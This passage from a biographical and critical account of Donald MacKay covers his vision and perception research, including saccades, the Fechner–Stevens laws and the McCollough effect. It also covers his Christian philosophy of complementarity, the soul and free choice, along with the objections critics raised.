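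Cancellation requires more precision than MacKay's scheme, which can ignore a small mismatch. If the brain's estimate of a 10-degree eye movement were wrong by a tenth, the world would still appear to jump by one degree, twice the width of the full moon, several times a second. *Detection of Stimulus Displacements Across Saccades is Capacity-Limited* reports that cancellation theories came into question when researchers discovered that the brain's information about eye position is not very accurate. People are also poor at noticing real movements of objects during a saccade, as we would expect if they assume by default that the world is still.

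Later research has supported this assumption without ruling out the copied order. *Visual Space Constructed by Saccade Motor Maps* describes a pathway through the thalamus, deep in the brain, that may carry the copy to the cortex. When researchers inactivated it in monkeys, the animals became less accurate at judging whether a target had moved, and a human patient with damage there had the same difficulty. This shows that the brain uses information about its own commands, but MacKay's kind of judgement would need it too. *Displacement detection is suppressed by the post-saccadic stimulus* finds that what the eye sees immediately after a saccade matters, and concludes that cancellation and the assumption of a stable world could both contribute. In *Causal Inference for Spatial Constancy across Saccades*, Atsma, Maij and colleagues (2016) ask how the brain weighs its memory of the earlier scene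 against the new image, which is close to how MacKay posed the problem.

### Two laws of perceived intensity

In 1963 MacKay applied the idea of an active, internal response to a long-standing disagreement about how strong a stimulus feels. Gustav Fechner, in the nineteenth century, had started from the smallest change that people can detect, which is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus. He assumed that each such change adds an equal amount of sensation, and so arrived at a logarithmic law:

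S = k log I

Here I is the intensity of the stimulus, S is the sensation and k is a constant. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens instead asked people to put numbers on what they felt, and the answers fitted a power law:

S = c Iⁿ

The exponent n varies with the kind of stimulus. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, a university teaching page, gives line length as a case where n is 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. Multiplying the intensity by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the sensation under Fechner's law but multiplies the sensation under Stevens's law, so the two laws cannot both describe the same quantity.

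MacKay proposed that they describe different quantities. Suppose the sense organ codes the stimulus I logarithmically, and the brain responds by generating a signal J of its own, which it also codes logarithmically and adjusts until the two codes match. If a and b are the scale factors of the two codes, then at the match:

a log I = b log J

Dividing by b gives log J = (a/b) log I, and therefore, with suitable units:

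J = I^(a/b)

This is Stevens's law with an exponent of a/b, provided that people's reports reflect the internal signal J. With a = 1 and b = 3, and logarithms to base 2, the figures are:

| Stimulus I | Incoming code, log₂ I | Matching signal J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 | 9 | 8 |

Each time the stimulus becomes eight times as strong, the incoming code rises by 3, following Fechner's law, and the matching signal doubles, following Stevens's law. The scheme also explains why the smallest change people can detect is proportional to the strength of the stimulus. If the smallest detectable step in the code is constant, it always corresponds to the same ratio between two stimuli.

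The derivation shows that logarithmic coding in the nerves is compatible with Stevens's results, but not that the brain contains such a matching signal. The ratio a/b can take any value, so the scheme fits any exponent an experimenter finds. A real test would have to measure a and b independently of people's reports.

### Cat cells and coloured after-effects

In 1975 MacKay and Hammond showed cats textured patterns like the visual noise and recorded from single nerve cells in the cats' visual cortex. The cells that physiologists call complex responded to moving texture, while simple cells, which prefer a bar or edge in a particular place, hardly did. This was hard to reconcile with the common view that complex cells get their information from simple ones.

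The same year, he and Valerie MacKay published a paper on what causes certain coloured after-effects to decay. She had returned to science after what she called "some fifteen domestic years". Her Keele doctoral thesis, *Associative Responses to Colour and Pattern in the Human Visual System* (1978), reports much fuller experiments on the McCollough effect, named after the psychologist who described it in 1965. To produce it, an observer looks alternately at, for example, red vertical stripes and green horizontal ones for several minutes. Afterwards, black-and-white vertical stripes look greenish and horizontal ones pinkish, and the effect can last for days.

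She measured its strength by having observers match or cancel the illusory colour with real coloured light. In ordinary light the strength fell roughly as the inverse cube root of time, so an effect measured after one hour would halve by eight hours and halve again by sixty-four. It stopped fading in darkness and began fading again when the light returned. Plain light weakened it as effectively as random patterns did, but looking at colourless stripes in the original directions weakened it much faster.

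Valerie MacKay concluded that exposure to the red and green stripes probably changes the connections between nerve cells, and she compared the after-effects with memory and conditioned responses. A common explanation was that the stripes tired out cells that detect edges, but tired cells should recover in the dark, and the after-effects did not fade there. She also produced the after-effects with textures that had no straight edges.

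## How did he reconcile brain science, free choice and Christian belief?

At Keele, MacKay studied the brain as a mechanism. MacKay (1959), in *Man as a Mechanism*, held that scientists could analyse the brain as they do the heart, lungs or kidneys. He believed that even a complete mechanical account of the brain would leave people responsible for their choices and Christian belief intact.

### Free Church, Hooykaas and the fellowship

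MacKay's father was a doctor and a minister of the Free Church of Scotland, a Calvinist church, and MacKay grew up knowing the Bible well. His faith faltered at St Andrews, according to Coghill's thesis, *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (2023), which draws on an unpublished biography by Valerie MacKay. Christians of the day often defended their religion with clever arguments about the limits of science, which did not convince him. His faith revived during the war, when a colleague at the Admiralty took him to an Anglican church whose vicar had once been a scientist.

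In 1948 the preacher Martyn Lloyd-Jones invited Reijer Hooykaas, a Dutch historian of science, to address the Research Scientists' Christian Fellowship in London. Hooykaas disagreed with Dutch Calvinists who wanted a distinctively Christian version of each science. He thought that there was no such thing as a "Christian chemistry" and that science should be free. MacKay said that Hooykaas had taught him to distinguish biblical faith from "rationalistic biblicism". MacKay joined the fellowship in 1948 and went to its conference every year afterwards. Haas calls him its leading thinker.

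### No gaps for God to fill

MacKay wanted Christians to break a habit that the philosopher Paul Helm describes in *The Contribution of Donald Mackay*. Theologians would claim that the Bible settled some question about the heavens, the earth's crust or early mankind, then retreat as scientists learned more. If God acts only where science has gaps, each discovery leaves him less to do. MacKay also objected on religious grounds, because he believed that God keeps every event in being at every moment, including the events that scientists can explain.

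In *The Clockwork Image* (1974) he asked readers to imagine an artist who draws a cricket match on a screen, frame by frame. A viewer could work out laws for the flight of the ball and the force of the bat without ever finding a gap that only the artist could fill. Yet the whole match depends on the artist. MacKay therefore did not think of a miracle as God breaking into a world that normally runs without him. He thought some miracles might have a natural explanation, such as wind and tide at the Red Sea, but that the resurrection of Jesus could not. He saw no biblical objection to the theory of evolution, but he opposed what he called Evolutionism, the belief that chance and natural selection leave God with no part in the origin of species.

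The cricket match analogy shows how a scientific account could be complete while everything still depended on God. But it gives no reason to believe in the artist, because a viewer who never meets a gap has no sign of the artist on the screen. MacKay looked for evidence in people's lives. He told Christianity Today that "you and I have to be the laboratory" and that the test is what happens to those who let God take hold of them.

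### Complementarity and "nothing-buttery"

MacKay called the relation between two such accounts complementarity. In 1958 he defined two descriptions as complementary if they refer to the same thing, each can in principle cover all of it, and they still make different assertions because their concepts can only be used under mutually exclusive conditions.

His favourite example was an advertising sign made of electric bulbs. An electrician can describe every bulb and wire without mentioning the advertisement, and a passer-by can report the advertisement without mentioning electricity. MacKay called this kind of complementarity hierarchical, with the message at the higher level. Changing the message requires changing the pattern of lit bulbs, but a few bulbs can fail without changing the message. Flat projections of a solid object, such as an architect's plan and elevation of a house, are complementary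 at the same level. In 1954 MacKay told the fellowship that even the most biblical statements about God were "selective projections" of one aspect at a time.

MacKay used the term "nothing-buttery" for the claim that once scientists have completely described something in physical terms, it is nothing but what they have described. By that reasoning, the sign would be nothing but bulbs, and the advertisement would be an illusion. MacKay knew that science sometimes does debunk a belief, so he needed a test. He asked whether a change in the disputed account would have required a change in the account that both sides accept. People once thought that a child had a hare-lip because a hare had crossed the mother's path. The genetic explanation would be the same with or without a hare, so it debunks that belief. But a different advertisement would have needed a different pattern of bulbs, so the electrician's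 account does not debunk the advertisement.

MacKay applied this to people by distinguishing the "I-story", what someone sees, remembers or believes, from the "brain story", what an observer could find in that person's nerve cells. A different memory would have needed different brain activity, so the brain story does not make the memory an illusion. MacKay insisted that people, not brains, do the thinking.

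The American physicist Cramer (1985), in *Science, Scientism and Christianity*, argued that we have to decide case by case whether one explanation excludes another, and that with the sign MacKay had shown only that science might not exclude Christianity. He also called the sign irrelevant, because the electrician and the advertiser don't contradict each other. MacKay (1986), in *MacKay vs. Cramer*, replied that he had chosen it for that reason. Nothing-buttery is the claim that one complete account leaves no room for another even when the two don't conflict, and the sign is a counterexample. MacKay was right about that, but Cramer's first objection stands, because everyone can read the sign, whereas believers and unbelievers disagree about whether the universe has a message at all.

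### A soul without a soul-substance

MacKay called his view of the soul "duality without dualism". Many Christians have followed Descartes in thinking of the soul as a separate substance that inhabits the body. MacKay did not find this incoherent, but he thought it unnecessary, found no warrant for it in the Bible, and suspected it was another attempt to keep scientists away from part of the person. As Helm explains MacKay's view, to have a soul is to have certain capacities, such as reasoning and repenting, which in this life depend on a body. God withdraws these capacities at death and gives the person a new body at the resurrection, much as someone might run the same software on new hardware. In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay therefore held that mechanistic brain science does nothing to discredit the Christian hope of eternal life.

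The comparison with software makes resurrection conceivable without a soul-substance. But a program can run on two computers at once, and two resurrected people could not both be the same dead man. MacKay therefore needed some further reason to call the resurrected person the original and not a copy.

In 1990 William Dembski accused MacKay of "semi-materialism". MacKay had written that conscious experience cannot change without a corresponding change in the brain, though the brain can change without altering experience. Dembski took this to mean that the brain determines the mind, and that the soul derives from the body. Barclay, an old friend of MacKay's from the fellowship, defended him in *Donald MacKay and Semi-materialism* (1991). He pointed out that people can lose part of the brain with no detectable effect on the mind, so the brain does not determine the mind.

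Barclay's defence fails on that point. If two minds can differ only when their brains differ, then identical brains must have identical minds. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, and Coghill agrees that MacKay's account fits the basic definition. But supervenience does not imply that the body produces the soul or that everything real is physical, so MacKay's words do not fully support Dembski's charge.

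### The prediction that Smith cannot share

If a brain is a mechanism, its owner's choices may follow from its earlier states, and it is hard to see how anyone could then be responsible for them. MacKay's answer began with a paradox that he recalled putting to the Ratio Club in 1952, possibly as the subject of his talk on the perils of self-awareness in machines. He imagined a "cerebroscope", an instrument that would let him look at any part of his own brain. Some states would always escape him, because seeing them would change them. He compared the result to the howl of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

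He published the full argument in *Mind* in 1960, as "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". He assumed that the brain is completely deterministic, although he did not claim to know that it is. Suppose Smith is about to choose between tea and coffee.

1. Whatever Smith believes has some physical form in his brain, so he cannot change a belief without changing his brain.
2. An onlooker with perfect instruments records the state of Smith's brain and correctly works out that he will choose tea. Smith knows nothing about this.
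3. The record describes the brain of a man who does not believe the prediction. If Smith came to believe it, his brain would no longer match the record, and the calculation would lose its basis.
4. The onlooker is therefore right to accept the record and what follows from it, but Smith would be wrong to accept the same record.

MacKay concluded that no complete description of Smith's immediate future has an "unconditional claim" to Smith's assent. In MacKay's sense, a description has such a claim when Smith would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it, if only he knew it. A prediction of the time of sunset has such a claim, because the sun will set then whatever Smith thinks. Once Smith has chosen, he can look at the onlooker's record and agree that it was accurate.

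A cleverer onlooker might allow for the effect of telling Smith. Suppose that his brain would lead him to act like this:

| What Smith believes | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction | Tea |
| "You will choose tea" | Coffee |
| "You will choose coffee" | Coffee |

The onlooker can now tell Smith that he will choose coffee, and this adjusted prediction will come true if Smith believes it. MacKay agreed that Smith would be right to believe it. But Smith would not be wrong to reject it, because then he would choose tea and the prediction would be false. Its truth depends on whether he accepts it, so it does not bind him in advance.

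MacKay's argument applies less well to people with fixed habits. Coghill says that anyone who examined his brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he would have a full English without beans, and that he would believe the prediction and fulfil it. If he would refuse the beans whatever he believed, he would be right to accept that prediction and wrong to reject it. MacKay's argument would still hold for a prediction of the complete state of Coghill's brain, but not for one about the beans. MacKay allowed that a vague prediction, or one unrelated to the parts of the brain that believing it would affect, might be almost as binding on the person it described as on an onlooker. Many everyday choices are probably like this, and his argument does little to show that they are open.

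### Is a predictable choice free?

McIntyre (1981) found the confusion over the argument perhaps as remarkable as the argument itself. MacKay had answered seventeen objections in an appendix to *The Clockwork Image*.

The main objection is that if the onlooker is right, earlier events have already determined that Smith will choose tea, even though Smith cannot know it. William Hasker, an American philosopher, made this objection in 1978 with the story of Osmo, who finds an old book that correctly describes his whole life, including his death in an air crash, and cannot escape what it foretells. Hasker argued that a free person is one about whom no such prediction exists, even one that nobody has read.

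MacKay replied that Hasker had mixed up two levels, the causes that determine what a brain does and the reasons that determine what a person ought to believe. Smith is not missing knowledge he could have had, because the onlooker's description would be wrong if Smith believed it. Smith still has to make up his mind, and without his decision there would be no choice. But MacKay had already conceded a good deal in 1971, when he wrote that such a man would be "deluding himself" if he thought he could falsify the onlookers' secret expectations.

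Hasker and MacKay disagreed about what freedom is. Hasker thought it required at least some human actions to have no sufficient prior cause. MacKay called the freedom to act in ways nobody could predict "freedom of caprice", and did not think responsibility required it. He asked only that the outcome depend on the person's own decision, and that the person have no obligation to regard it as inevitable.

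MacKay's test does separate reflexes from choices, so Hasker was not quite fair when he finally complained that nobody could ever fail it and that passing it therefore meant nothing. If a doctor tells Smith that his knee will jerk when she taps it, he would be right to believe her and wrong not to, because the reflex does not depend on his beliefs. But the test cannot separate a free choice from a compulsive one, since the brain of a man who cannot stop washing his hands would also change if he came to believe a prediction about it. MacKay said that a free agent must be "in a position" to make the decision, and he would have to rely on that condition to exclude compulsive choices.

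Cramer raised a related difficulty about the adjusted prediction. Smith might not be wrong to disbelieve it, but in a deterministic brain earlier causes also settle whether he does. Assuming that he can choose therefore assumes what MacKay set out to prove. "If this is freedom, it isn't worth much," Cramer wrote. MacKay listed seven misstatements in Cramer's article. He said that his argument concerned a prediction that nobody shows to Smith, so the question of whether Smith can choose to believe it "does not even arise". That is a fair answer for the original prediction but not for the adjusted one, which the onlooker has to show to Smith.

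Coghill defends MacKay's conclusion but finds a logical slip in the reasoning. Determinism makes it necessary that *if* Smith's brain is in a certain state, he will choose tea, but it does not make the choice necessary in itself. Smith can accept the "if" statement as readily as the onlooker can, and neither can call the choice inevitable without that condition. Coghill (2023), in *Behind the eye*, summarises a repaired version of the argument, in which the future is open to Smith in a world where someone tells him the prediction, but not in a world where nobody does. Nobody has ever received such a prediction, so we all seem to be in the second world, where Hasker's objection still applies.

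### God's decrees

MacKay believed that God is sovereign over everything that happens in every human life. He also thought his argument could end the dispute between Calvinists, who stress God's control, and Arminians, who stress human freedom. He suggested that God is related to people as an author is to characters. If a character called Smith learned what the author had written about him and believed it, he would no longer be the character in that story.

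Calvinists hold that God keeps his decrees secret. Helm noticed that on MacKay's account God would have to, because telling Smith the decree about him would make it false. Helm also asked what this would mean for the relation between God the Father and Jesus as a human being, but left the question open.

The Gospel story of Peter's denial is awkward for MacKay. Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him that same night, and Peter refuses to believe it but then does it. When Coghill raised this after one of the Gifford Lectures, MacKay compared the prediction to a parent encouraging a child by saying that the child will win a race. The comparison is weak because encouragement works when the child believes it, and Peter rejected what he heard.

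MacKay argued that if two people in conversation each tried to know the other's brain completely, each would also have to know his own, because the other's brain would contain a representation of it. He thought this requirement would also limit what God could know in dialogue with a human being. He concluded that a God who knows everything and also talks with people must be more than one person, which agrees with the Christian doctrine of the Trinity.

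### Skinner and the Gifford Lectures

On 17 October 1971, MacKay debated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner on *Firing Line*, William F. Buckley's American television programme. Skinner was the leading advocate of behaviourism, which MacKay regarded as a form of nothing-buttery because it reduced people to their behaviour. Haas says the debate made MacKay "an evangelical folk hero". According to Coghill, Skinner was struggling late in the programme, and when Buckley began to take advantage of this, MacKay offered Skinner a graceful way out.

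MacKay lectured often in North America, to student groups, colleges and societies of Christian scientists. At a picnic on a Canadian farm in the late 1970s, rain forced him to finish his talk in the barn. He last visited in September 1986, when he knew that his cancer was grave. On the 19th he received an honorary degree from Gordon College in Massachusetts, and that evening he spoke at Harvard Medical School.

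From 27 October to 11 November he gave ten Gifford Lectures at Glasgow, titled "Under Our Own Microscope", on what people can learn about themselves from the study of the brain. Coghill, who attended, attributes the tight schedule to MacKay's illness. The terms of the lectureship exclude arguments from special revelation, such as the Bible, and MacKay kept to them strictly. He died of lymphoma in 1987, in February according to *An I Behind the Eye* and in March according to Coghill.

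Valerie MacKay edited the lectures with help from the Glasgow professor Neil Spurway, and they appeared in 1991 as *Behind the Eye*. *An I Behind the Eye* (1992), a long review by a Canadian chemist, praises the book for setting MacKay's philosophy beside the science that prompted it. The reviewer was least convinced by a chapter suggesting that new ideas may come from random processes in the brain, and thought MacKay had conceded too much to scientific fashion.

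### Did his faith help or harm his work?

Husbands and Holland call MacKay the leading scientific apologist for Christianity of his day. Haas goes further and writes that no evangelical since the Second World War had influenced the English-speaking discussion of science and Christianity as MacKay had. Haas was writing for the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christian scientists that had made MacKay an honorary member, and he admits that more liberal Christians were less receptive.

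Philosophers now rarely mention MacKay, and Coghill thinks MacKay was partly responsible for this. Of the 101 references in *Behind the Eye*, 40 are to MacKay's own work. In his last decade he did not discuss the papers by Harry Frankfurt and Peter van Inwagen that had become central to the debate on free will.

Horace Barlow, who had known MacKay in the Ratio Club, was much less favourable than Haas and thought that religious conviction had marred his work. It is hard to see how MacKay's faith could have affected his measurements of flickering patterns or eye movements. It is more likely to have affected an experiment on people with split brains. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy, and the Nobel prizewinner Roger Sperry had suggested that this left two persons in one skull. MacKay believed in the unity of the person,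 so he had a stake in whether Sperry was right.

In 1982 he and Valerie MacKay reported that they could make the two halves compete, but only up to a point, after which the patient acted as one person again. They took this as evidence, though not conclusive, that the patient was still a single person. But other nerve pathways still connect the two halves, and these might have restored agreement whether Sperry was right or wrong.
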